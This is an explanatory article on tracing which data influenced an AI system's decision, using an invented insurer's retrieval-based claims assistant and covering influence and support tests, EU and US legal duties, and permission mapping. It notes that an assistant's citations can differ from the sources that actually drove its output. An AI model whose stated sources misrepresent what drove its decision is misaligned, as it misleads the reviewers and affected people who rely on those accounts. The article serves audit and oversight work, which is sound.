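# Knowing which data influenced an AI system's decision

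## What counts as an input to an AI decision

Organisations use AI systems to make decisions, or to prepare them for a person to sign: whether to grant a loan, whom to interview, which insurance claims to pay. Someone may later ask which data influenced a particular result. This question is part of algorithmic transparency, the principle that people who use an algorithm, regulate it or are affected by it should be able to see the factors that drive its decisions. The principle dates back to the 1970s and the automated scoring of consumer credit. A simple credit score uses a short, fixed list of fields, such as income and missed payments. A system built on a language model has no fixed list because it may search document stores, query databases and carry notes over from earlier jobs. Its operator can often say which data the system had permission to open and can sometimes say which data it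 retrieved, but can rarely say which data changed the outcome.

### The insurer's refusal

In an invented case, a household claims on its home insurance for water damage to a kitchen floor. The insurer's AI assistant, which prepares claims for a human handler, recommends refusing this one. The assistant has access to 40,000 documents, including policies, surveyors' reports, letters and internal guidance. Its search for this claim returned 20 passages, and eight of them, P1 to P8, went into the prompt. The written recommendation cites P1, the policy clause that excludes slow leaks, and P4, a surveyor's report on the pipe. One of the uncited passages, P6, is a handler's note about an earlier claim from the same address.

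The household asks which data led to the refusal. The obvious answer, "P1 and P4", may be wrong for reasons that depend on how the assistant works.

The system's central part is a language model, a program that developers have trained on a very large body of text to generate new text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens before it, and the software draws one. The context is the text the model has available at that step. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 post by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes system instructions, tools, external data and message history in the context.

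Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to get an organisation's own documents into the context. A program searches a document store for the passages that best match the question and pastes them into the prompt, and the model answers from them. Anthropic defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model picks a tool, such as a search engine, a database or an email account. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model then picks the next step. The insurer's assistant is a simple agent that uses RAG.

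### The routes by which data enters

Some influences on the recommendation predate the household's claim. Training sets the model's parameters, and a model trained on thousands of pages about home insurance may well write "gradual leaks fall outside cover" without having been given the policy. The insurer's standing instructions also predate the claim. A developer wrote them once, perhaps with a line telling the assistant to be strict about late notification, and they appear at the top of every context. A log of the documents the assistant opened would not list the training data or the standing instructions.

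The eight passages arrive through search, and other material arrives through tools, such as a database reply giving the policy's start date, a weather record or an error message. The handler's text is also an input. If the handler typed "looks like another slow leak to me, please draft", that remark is in the context along with the surveyor's report. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) treats a user's suggestion as external information, like a retrieved passage, a tool output, another AI's answer or a note in the system prompt, and applies one test of influence to all of them.

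Memory is the easiest route to overlook. Anthropic describes two forms. An agent can write notes to a file outside the context and read them back in later. Or, when a conversation nears the length limit, the model can summarise it and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. In Anthropic's coding tool, the summary drops redundant tool outputs. Suppose the insurer's assistant summarised a claims manual in March and the insurer withdrew the manual in June. The summary could still influence refusals in October, although nobody can open the manual any more.

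The same post suggests two smaller ways that data can influence a decision. Agents often browse lists of files before opening any, and they use folder names, naming conventions and timestamps to decide what to do next, so a file called "suspected_fraud_2024" might influence a decision even if the agent never opens it. Larger systems also hand work to sub-agents, which may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. The main model then works from the summary without having the documents in its context.

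Official definitions of "input" do not cover all of this. The EU's AI Act, as it stood in May 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines input data as the data a system receives or collects for itself and bases its output on. It defines training data separately, as the data developers use to fit the system's learnable parameters. An insurer could therefore disclose all its "input data" and leave out its training data. The OECD, an intergovernmental body with a similar definition of an AI system, uses "input" more broadly. Its inputs enter both during development and after deployment, and can include knowledge, rules and code. Under that definition, the standing instructions are clearly an input. Anyone who receives a list of "inputs" should check which definition it uses.

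### Five questions in place of one

"Which data was behind this?" can mean any of the following:

- What could the system reach? Reachable data is everything its accounts, connectors and tools would let it open.
- What did it fetch? Fetched data is what it opened or retrieved during this piece of work.
- What was in the context when the model produced the output?
- What influenced the output?
- What supports the output?

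If someone kept the records, permissions and records show which data the system could reach, which it fetched and which was in its context. It is harder to determine which data influenced the decision and which data supports it, and "influence" and "support" each need an exact definition.

### Influence

An input influenced an output if removing or changing it, with all else fixed, changes the output or its probability. Write $C$ for the context, $s$ for one item in it and $y$ for the output, here a recommendation to refuse. The influence of $s$ is then the difference

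$$\Delta(s) = p(y \mid C) - p(y \mid C \setminus s)$$

where $C \setminus s$ is the same context without $s$. Suppose the assistant recommends refusal in 90% of runs with all eight passages in place and in 35% of runs without P6. The influence of P6 is 0.55. If taking out P1 leaves the rate at 90%, the influence of P1 is zero, citation or no citation. A negative value is influence as well: such a passage pulled towards paying, and the assistant recommended refusal in spite of it.

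The definition uses probabilities because the software draws tokens at random, so the same prompt can yield a refusal on one run and a payment on the next. A different result on a single rerun is therefore weak evidence that an input influenced the decision. The "all else fixed" condition is equally important, because if the search engine replaces P6 with a ninth passage, the test measures the effect of the swap rather than the effect of removing P6.

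Researchers write the same idea in several ways, and the versions can disagree. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, measure the drop in the logarithm of the probability of the original response. The probability of a long text is a product of many token probabilities and therefore minute, and logarithms keep the numbers readable. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, take as their ideal measure a comparison of the whole spread of possible outputs with and without one document, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

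$$D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, R)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid q, R \setminus r_i)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $R$ is the set of retrieved documents and $r_i$ is the one removed. The value is zero when removal changes nothing and grows as the two distributions differ more. If refusing and paying are the only outcomes, the figures above for P6 give about 0.66. Faizan and Alharthi did not compute this quantity because their set-up gave no access to the model's token probabilities. As a stand-in, they measured how much the words of the answer, and to a lesser extent its citations, change when the model answers again without the document.

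Zhou and colleagues instead use a yes-or-no rule. Each piece of information in their tests points to a known answer. They record the model's answer with the piece present, then sample four answers without it. The piece counts as influential if the model gave the answer it points to when the piece was present, and at most one of the four reruns gives that answer. It counts as non-influential if three or four reruns give that answer, or if the model didn't give it with the piece present. If exactly two reruns give it, they leave the piece unscored. If a passage leads the model to correct it and so changes the answer to something else, the passage is non-influential under this rule but influential under the difference formula. Two vendors could therefore report opposite findings about the same passage while both applying their definitions correctly.

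It also has to be clear which output is being explained. Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow the output to be a whole response or a single statement in it, and a source to be anything from a document down to a word. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing outputs by meaning as well as by probability. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A source matters if, without it, the model would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would have answered "3,475,000 metres", which means the same thing. For the household, the output that matters is the refusal, and a passage that changes only the wording of the letter has not influenced the refusal.

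All these definitions concern behaviour. Zhou and colleagues say their measure captures whether the answer depends on a piece of information, not whether the model relies on it internally. Information that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway therefore counts as non-influential, regardless of what happened inside the model. Duplicates raise a similar problem. If P1 and P2 both quote the exclusion clause, removing only one may leave the recommendation unchanged, even though removing both reverses it.

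"Influence" also has a much weaker technical sense. PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for recording provenance (where data came from and what people or programs did to it), treats influence as a capacity to have an effect, and LinkML's *Class* entry on the term lists usage as one way to have that effect. Software that reports influence in this sense may be reporting only that a passage went into the prompt.

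### Support

A source supports a statement if its content justifies the statement, whether or not the model relied on it. Worledge and colleagues list three common tests, from strictest to most flexible: the statement appears word for word in the source, it fairly paraphrases part of the source, or it follows logically from the source. These tests depend only on the statement and the source, so the same sources would support the statement if a different model or a person had written it.

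In ordinary prose, one statement can support another more or less strongly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record and explain the work of agents, builds this into its definition of support. A source supports a claim if its content, taken as true, raises the justification for the claim above a threshold that the assessors set beforehand. A third party should be able to judge this from the source and the claim alone. The agent need not have opened the source, and citing it is not enough. If the assessors never state their threshold, other people will not reproduce their verdicts.

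Because the source is "taken as given," it can support a statement without being true. If the surveyor misdated the leak, P4 still supports a statement that repeats the wrong date. The survey's introduction is less precise on this point, with its remark that a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing. Under the survey's definition, falsehood alone does not remove support, and its worked example of such an item depends on the item having prompted the action without warranting it.

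Worledge and colleagues named two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution finds sources that caused it. They confined contributive attribution to training data, where removing a source means comparing the model with one trained without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied both kinds to the context, where removing a source only requires running the model again. They argue for keeping the two separate using the case of a model that misreads a fact. If P4 says the pipe leaked for two weeks and the recommendation says two months, a corroborative search might well return nothing, because no passage supports "two months". A contributive test should point to P4, the passage the model misread, so the handler can check it and correct the error. If the model had instead drawn the statement from its training, a contributive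 test of the context should not attribute it to any passage.

Wang and colleagues distinguish what happened during execution, what influenced an outcome, and what evidence supports it. What happened includes which passages the software supplied to each step. A step may consume ten passages but depend on only one. A careful record, such as the typed graph that the survey proposes, marks consumption, dependence and support as different links because each needs different proof.

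### Why the answers do not nest

An investigator who assumes that the figures 40,000, 20, 8 and 2 narrow toward the influential data will look in the wrong places.

Data outside the 40,000 documents can also influence the decision. The withdrawn claims manual is not among them, but its summary is in the context and may determine the outcome of the case. The pages from which the model learned what insurers usually exclude are probably not among them either. Deleting a document or revoking access to it prevents the system from fetching it again, but does not remove a summary already in the context or undo what the model learned in training.

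A source can also influence a decision without justifying it. P6 records an earlier claim from the same address and contains nothing about the cause of this leak. If removing it cuts the refusal rate from 90% to 35%, it drove the recommendation, even though a fair reader would say it does not support a finding of slow leakage. Wang and colleagues analyze the equivalent case in which a tool output changes the final decision without justifying the final claim. They argue that the correct record often shows that the step used the output and the action depended on it, but not that the output supported the claim.

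The reverse also happens. P1 may fully justify the refusal even though the model would have recommended refusal without it. The difference matters most with the handler's remark about "another slow leak". Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's agreement with a user's suggested answer independently corroborates the user if the model would have given that answer anyway, but adds no evidence if the model gave it only because the user suggested it. The handler would see the same recommendation in both cases. A document can even support a decision without being retrieved. If one of the roughly 39,980 documents that the search never returned were a plumber's invoice proving a sudden burst, it would justify paying the claim whether or not the assistant found it.

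Faizan and Alharthi give a small example from a working system. They asked a three-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, whether two film directors shared a nationality, then removed the retrieved documents one at a time. One of the cited sources had only weak influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. The influence score depends mostly on how many words of the answer change, so rewording alone counts as influence. This single example shows that the sources a model cites can differ from those that influence its answer, but not how often this happens.

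The evidence for each answer also differs in strength. Wang and colleagues distinguish records the software produces as it runs, judgements a person or model makes afterwards, and the agent's own declarations, such as its citations. They rank the agent's declarations as the weakest evidence.

| Question | In the insurer's case | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| What could the system reach? | 40,000 documents | The permissions of its accounts, connectors and tools |
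| What did it fetch? | 20 passages, plus any tool results | Access logs and the record of the run |
| What was in the context? | P1 to P8, the standing instructions, the handler's message, tool results, notes from memory | The complete prompt, saved at every step |
| What influenced the output? | Unknown until someone tests it | Repeated runs with an item removed or changed; for training data, a comparison with a model trained without it |
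| What supports it? | P1 and P4, if an independent reader agrees | A comparison of source and statement, by a person or a model acting as judge |

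## Why organisations must know which data was used

The household whose insurance claim was refused wants to know why. A data protection authority might want proof that the insurer's explanation is true. The claims manager might want a list of other refusals that involved the same surveyor, and the insurer's lawyers might want to know whether the assistant ever opened their advice. All of them could ask "which data did it use?", but each needs an answer to a different one of the five questions. An operator who doesn't identify which one can spend weeks running influence tests for someone who needed an access log, or send an access log to someone who is entitled to the reason for a decision.

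### Logs and explanations under the EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system and market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. An insurer that buys a claims assistant, for example, is a deployer.

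Article 12, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation. The article lists detailed log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. That log must show when someone used the system, which reference database it checked, which input data produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a hiring or credit assistant could therefore record errors, start times and version changes, save none of the passages the model read, and argue that this meets Article 12. A regulator might well disagree, since it is hard to monitor a system that works from documents without knowing which documents it had.

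Providers must keep these logs under Article 19, and deployers under Article 26(6). Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a deployer whose vendor holds the records may have little to keep. Six months is also short for a dispute. A job applicant who learns eight months later that software ranked her last may find that the provider and the employer have both deleted their logs.

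Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. "Main elements" plainly covers the grounds of the decision, but it is much less clear that it covers the particular documents that led the model to its output.

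The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The logging duties therefore do not yet bind anyone in late 2026. Whether Article 86 applies yet is less certain, because it concerns only high-risk systems but is in a different chapter of the Act from the logging duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the Act with the changes marked, so readers can use it to check the wording of any article they plan to rely on.

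None of this is likely to help the household, because the insurance entry in Annex III, as adopted, covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not a claim for a wet kitchen floor. Data protection law already applies and is the household's better option.

### What the GDPR gives the person affected

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. For decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained in February 2025 what that phrase requires.

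The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company pleaded trade secrecy and lost, but then told her nothing more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score showing very good credit standing, although the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

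An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, to check the company's account. The Court of Justice instead held that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data the process used, even if the process is complex. For profiling like CK's, the Court added that the national court could accept an explanation of how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

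If the insurer sends the household a complete log, with the prompt, eight passages and every tool call, it has described all the steps but probably failed to explain the refusal. It might do better to say that the assistant used a note about an earlier claim from the household's address, and that without the note it would probably have recommended payment. But the insurer can say the second part only if someone has tested what the assistant recommends without the note.

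The ruling does not settle what "used" means for a language model. In a conventional credit score, a field in the formula usually has a weight and so affects the result, but a passage in the assistant's context may have had no influence. The saved prompt is enough to answer the household if "used" means "placed in the context", but the insurer has to run tests if it means "influenced the outcome". The words "actually applied" and the remark about a different result suggest the second reading, though the Court was considering a score and did not make that kind of explanation compulsory. The cautious course is for the insurer to disclose all the household's personal data in the context and, where it knows, to say which data changed the outcome.

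The insurer might reply that Article 15(1)(h) does not apply because its handler made the decision. An earlier ruling, SCHUFA (2023), weakens that defence. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court held a credit score to be an automated decision in itself where a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding on a contract. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company sold to another, so the ruling does not automatically cover an in-house recommendation. The insurer's defence is still weak if its handler approves nearly everything the assistant proposes. If the handler does weigh the evidence independently, the household still has its ordinary right of access, which the CJEU named as the proper route for checking that personal data are correct.

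An organisation that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person receives. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because a member state cannot fix the result of that weighing in advance. If the earlier claim in P6 came from a previous owner of the house, the note contains a stranger's data, and the insurer could ask the authority to decide whether the household may see it. The assistant's standing instructions might raise the same problem if a vendor wrote them and treats them as confidential. In both cases the insurer must be able to produce the material, so claiming secrecy would help it little if it had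 kept no records.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have entitled US applicants to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Telling an applicant that their score was too low is not enough.

To meet this duty, a lender needs to know which data influenced the decision. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends refusal, and the lender's letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason. If the recommendation was actually based on an overdraft two years earlier, the stated reason is wrong, however specific it is, and the applicant may spend a year trying to fix something that did not matter. Lenders have established ways of computing which fields lowered a score in a conventional scoring model, but for a model that reads free text, they need some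 other evidence that the stated reason was the real one.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders who refuse credit based on complex algorithms must give specific and accurate reasons, even when their models are hard to interpret. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the circular as covering lenders that use AI or machine learning in any aspect of their credit decisions. A second circular, 2023-03, dealt with lenders that pick reasons from the CFPB's sample forms.

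Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB (2025) withdrew a large body of guidance effective 12 May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one. Compliance guides written before that date often cite both as current.

Lenders in late 2026 still have to give specific reasons, despite the withdrawal. The circulars interpreted a statute and a regulation, and withdrawing them repealed neither. The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB did not question the content or conclusions of any of the 67 documents. The agency's general reason for withdrawing them was a policy of not issuing guidance, and it said it might reinstate some. But lenders no longer have the agency's account of how the duty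 to give reasons applies to complex models, and a court would have to work that out from the statute and the regulation.

### What bank examiners look for

Banks answer to supervisors as well as customers, and US supervisors changed their guidance twice in 2026. In April the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing 2011 guidance on "model risk", the harm a bank can suffer by relying on a faulty model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI, and describes both as new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not an AI assistant that reads the loan file and drafts a recommendation. It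 sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that it will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name is misleading because, as Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains, the OCC adopted the term under an executive order to cover technologies that officials previously called artificial intelligence. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) stresses that the document creates no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework matters in practice because examiners may refer to it when they visit.

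According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), OCC examiners may consider which data and systems an AI tool can access, how sensitive the data are and whether the bank can explain or trace the tool's outputs. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, in the National Law Review, adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. The framework's risk factors also include "provenance", but this refers to whether the model or service is the bank's own or a third party's, so a bank could score well on it without knowing where a retrieved document came from.

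Examiners were asking about AI tools' use of data before the framework appeared. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who said that supervisors were probing whether AI tools can open or infer data beyond their authorised limits. A map of an assistant's permissions would not reveal what it can infer. For example, an assistant with no access to medical records might still work out an illness from pharmacy payments. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which also relies on unnamed sources, reported that by October US regulators were asking whether banks could clearly track and audit AI agents' decisions.

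Good permissions and a complete trace would answer most of these questions. An examiner who can see the limits on a payment agent and follow its recorded steps usually has enough to do the job. Knowing which data influenced a decision matters mainly when a customer is entitled to a reason for it, and the Greenberg Traurig article makes clear that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations.

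### The organisation's own reasons

An organisation would need much of this information even if no regulator required it. Suppose the handler accepts, after an appeal, that the refusal was wrong. Paying the household corrects only that case. To stop the error recurring, the insurer has to know whether the surveyor's report had the wrong date, the search missed the plumber's invoice, the policy clause was out of date or the assistant gave too much weight to an earlier claim. Each fault needs a different fix, and the refusal letter doesn't show which one occurred.

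The insurer must next find everyone else the fault affected. Steptoe advises banks to consider whether they can identify affected customers and reconstruct erroneous actions, and the insurer has the same problem. Suppose it learns in October that one surveyor's moisture meter was faulty all spring. His reports were in the context for 300 recommendations, and the assistant cited them in 120. If the insurer searches only for citations, it will miss the other 180 claims, and some of those households may have lost money because of a report that nobody mentioned to them. It is safer to review all 300. If time is short, the insurer can run each claim ten times with the report and ten times without it, 6,000 runs in all, and first reopen the claims where the result changes. It shouldn't close the rest on that evidence alone, because duplicates of a report can mask its influence.

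The insurer may need to check more than 300 claims. If the assistant saved a note to its memory in April that "properties on this estate show long-term damp", the faulty readings could have affected claims whose context never contained any of the reports. To find those claims, the insurer has to know which data the note was based on.

Organisations also need to know which data was used when they handle deletion requests. The CJEU lists correction, erasure and restriction of processing among the rights that access to one's data enables people to exercise. When a former customer validly asks an insurer to erase a letter, copies may remain in the search index, in saved prompts and in the assistant's summaries. With a record of which runs had the letter in context, staff know where to look. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs for legal claims, so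 staff also have to know which decisions the letter was used in before they delete evidence for those decisions.

Some material should never enter an AI system's context. An opponent normally can't force a client to disclose privileged material, meaning confidential communications between the client and its lawyers, but the material can lose that protection if it gets out. A firm that handles claims for two competing insurers has to keep their files apart. If its AI assistant opens one insurer's legal advice while working for the other, that is a breach even if the advice doesn't affect the output. The first evidence to check is therefore the permissions and the access log. Whether the advice influenced the output matters later, when the other insurer asks if the firm has to redo the work.

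If a person is meant to have made the decision, the insurer also needs a record of what that person had on the screen. TechTarget, a technology publisher, distinguishes an audit trail, which shows what happened, when and who approved it, from a decision trail, which adds the evidence available, what the AI did with it and what the human reviewer saw. Its main example is hiring, where software may conduct an interview, summarise it and pass the summary to a manager who never reads the transcript. Similarly, the insurer's handler may have seen only the recommendation and the two cited passages. A saved prompt shows that the model had P6, but not that the handler did.

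### The case for testing outcomes instead

A sceptic could accept all of this and still call the effort misplaced, because most people care mainly about whether the system decides well, and an organisation can test that without tracing any inputs. It can run the assistant on 1,000 old claims that experienced handlers settled with care and count the disagreements. It can also compare refusal rates between districts, or submit pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's age. These tests catch errors whatever their cause, even if nobody thought to record it. They also catch patterns that no single case reveals. For example, every passage behind one refusal may be accurate and relevant even though the assistant refuses older claimants twice as often as younger ones.

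Supervisors give this view some support. The OCC guidance of April 2026 includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's results with what actually happened, as part of validation. The November framework ties the strictness of controls to the consequences of failure and the system's autonomy, more than to its technical sophistication. For an organisation deciding whether to deploy an assistant, the sceptic seems to be right. Outcome tests should come first, and a system that refuses one valid claim in eight should go back to its developers, however well documented it is.

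Outcome tests are not enough on their own, though. If the assistant is right on 98% of 10,000 claims, 200 households have a wrong answer, and the test on old claims does not identify them. The rights in EU and US law belong to individuals, who can fairly object that average accuracy does not address their own case. Outcome tests also need correct answers to compare with, and if nobody appeals a refusal, the correct answer may never be established. When a test does find a problem, developers need to know which inputs caused it before they can fix it.

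The objection about records is harder to answer because keeping more of them does create risks. A full trace of the household's claim copies eight documents, some with personal data, into a second place that staff have to secure and eventually clear. Greenberg Traurig reports that the OCC framework itself lists sensitive information in prompts and logs as a risk. Litigation is another risk, since the household's lawyer could use the handler's remark, "looks like another slow leak to me", as evidence. TechTarget, which argues for decision trails, accepts that nobody should document every internal calculation or treat every output as a future courtroom exhibit.

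Keeping no records is still the worse choice for consequential decisions. Records that count against an insurer in one dispute can clear it in another, and without the saved context an insurer cannot rerun a disputed claim with the data the system had at the time. A sensible policy would save enough to rebuild the context of consequential decisions, let few people read it, and delete it on a schedule that staff suspend once a dispute begins. An organisation needs to save far less for an assistant that only drafts internal emails.

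The last objection is that explanations can reassure people without informing them. In CK's case, "equal weighting" sounded fair and precise, but it came with a score that contradicted the refusal. The Viennese court feared that a right to information would be useless if companies could give false information that nobody could check. The CJEU only partly addressed that fear. It required the company to explain the profile it had actually applied and gave authorities and courts a role where secrets need protecting, but it did not endorse the expert's list of other people's scores as a general means of checking. Someone in CK's position can often discover that an explanation is wrong only if another document contradicts it.

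Reviewers inside the organisation can be falsely reassured in the same way. As Greenberg Traurig describes the OCC's view, approving outputs at high volume, with too little time to intervene, can undermine human oversight. A tidy recommendation with two citations makes approval quicker, but the handler cannot tell from the page whether the cited sources influenced the result. This is a reason to demand evidence that suits the request, along with the explanation.

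| Demand | Question reached | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6): event logs for high-risk systems (stand-alone systems from December 2027) | Partly what the system fetched and had in context | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of a high-risk system's role and the decision's main elements | Influence, loosely defined | A plain account that the saved context and the reviewer's record bear out |
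| GDPR, general right of access: a copy of one's personal data | Reach, fetch and context | The data themselves, including copies in prompts and notes |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): how an automated decision came about | Context, and probably influence | The personal data in the context, with results from changing or removing them |
| US credit law: specific reasons for a refusal | Influence | Reasons that tests show to have driven the result |
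| Bank examiners: limits on data access | Reach | Permissions, and tests that try to exceed them |
| Bank examiners: reconstructing significant actions | Fetch and context | A complete trace |
| Correcting a wrong decision | Influence and support | Reruns, and an independent reading of the sources |
| Finding others whom a bad document affected | Context first, then influence | A search of saved prompts and memory notes, then reruns |
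| Erasing a person's data | Reach and context | A list of stores, indexes, prompts and notes that hold copies |
| Keeping privileged or client files apart | Reach and fetch | Permissions and access logs |
| Showing that the system decides well overall | None of the five | Outcome tests across many cases |

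## Mapping and limiting the data a system can reach

A map of reachable data lists everything a system could open and the permission that gives it access to each item. Most of the work in making one is finding permissions that nobody set up with the system in mind. The insurer's claims assistant, for example, could open 40,000 documents. The team that installed it had asked for one folder of about 3,000 home-insurance documents, and the other 37,000 came with permissions that colleagues had set up years earlier for unrelated reasons.

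### Listing the systems and their accounts

The map starts with an inventory of AI systems, which purchase records alone cannot provide. Approved tools such as Canva, Google Workspace and Adobe integrations now include AI features, according to TechTarget's *The next enterprise AI problem is visibility*. Many such features arrive in software updates, so no purchase triggers a review, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI is becoming enterprise security’s biggest blind spot*. The administrator's settings in each product usually show which AI features are on. The company directory, which manages staff accounts, usually lists the outside applications that someone has authorised to read company data.

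Neither source shows when a handler pastes a surveyor's report into a chatbot on her own phone. Security staff call this unapproved use of AI "shadow AI". Help Net Security reports that 47% of companies' use of generative AI goes through personal accounts, but does not name the research behind the figure. The practical way to find such use is to ask people, who will answer more honestly if they won't lose the tool by admitting they use it. TechTarget warns that blunt restrictions can create more shadow AI, because employees work around them.

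Suppose the insurer's inventory lists the claims assistant, a "summarise" button that an update added to the email program, and an automation that a fraud analyst built to draft notes on suspicious claims. The next step is to find the identity each one runs under, which is the account the file store checks before opening any file.

Some systems use the permissions of whoever is asking, so when a handler asks the assistant for a file, it can reach whatever she can. The map then has to specify a person and a date, because the same assistant reaches different data for a trainee than for the head of claims. Other systems use a service account, which belongs to the software and stays the same for every user. This makes the map simpler, but a handler with no right to open motor claims may be able to get their contents by asking the assistant. Some products search with a service account and then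 remove results that the user could not have opened. If the filter works, the reachable data is limited to what both the service account and the user can open.

Automations that staff build for themselves often inherit the permissions of the employee who created them, according to Help Net Security. If the fraud analyst moves to a more senior job, her automation may gain access to more files even though nobody has edited it.

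### From a narrow role to 40,000 documents

The insurer's assistant uses a service account. Its effective permissions are what the account can actually open after someone has followed every group, link and connector that applies to it. For groups, the rule is a union:

$$R(a) = \bigcup_{g \in G(a)} D(g)$$

Here $G(a)$ contains the account $a$ and every group it belongs to, directly or through other groups, and $D(g)$ is the set of documents that $g$ may open. Because the formula takes a union, another membership can only add documents, unless the store also supports explicit denials, which have to be subtracted.

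An administrator put the assistant's account in the Home Claims group, which had access to the right folder. But in 2019 somebody had placed Home Claims inside the larger Claims group so its members would get departmental notices, and Claims was already inside Operations. The account could therefore open everything that either larger group could. It could also open a site left over from a 2021 software change, which a contractor had shared with everyone in the company directory, including service accounts.

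| Documents | Why the assistant can open them | Number added |
|---|---|---|
| Home policies, surveyors' reports and guidance | The role the team asked for | 3,000 |
| Motor, travel and liability claims | Home Claims is inside Claims | 13,000 |
| Complaints, supplier letters and call notes | Claims is inside Operations | 6,000 |
| Old migration site | Open to everyone in the directory | 18,000 |
| Total, counting each document once | | 40,000 |

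P6, the note about the earlier claim, came from the migration site. The contractor had copied thousands of handlers' notes there so that staff could check them against the new system, and nobody had meant the assistant to use them.

Shared links need a separate check because they don't appear in any list of group members. If a link works for anyone who has it, the assistant can reach the document as long as it can find the link, perhaps in an email or another document, and has a tool that can follow it. Connectors, the software that joins an assistant to another system such as a mailbox or a customer database, often hold their own credentials. A connector that an administrator approved to "read all mailboxes" can read all of them, even if the assistant's own role is narrower. The count of 40,000 also leaves out things that are not documents, such as the policy database, the weather service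 and the assistant's memory notes, so the map needs to list these separately.

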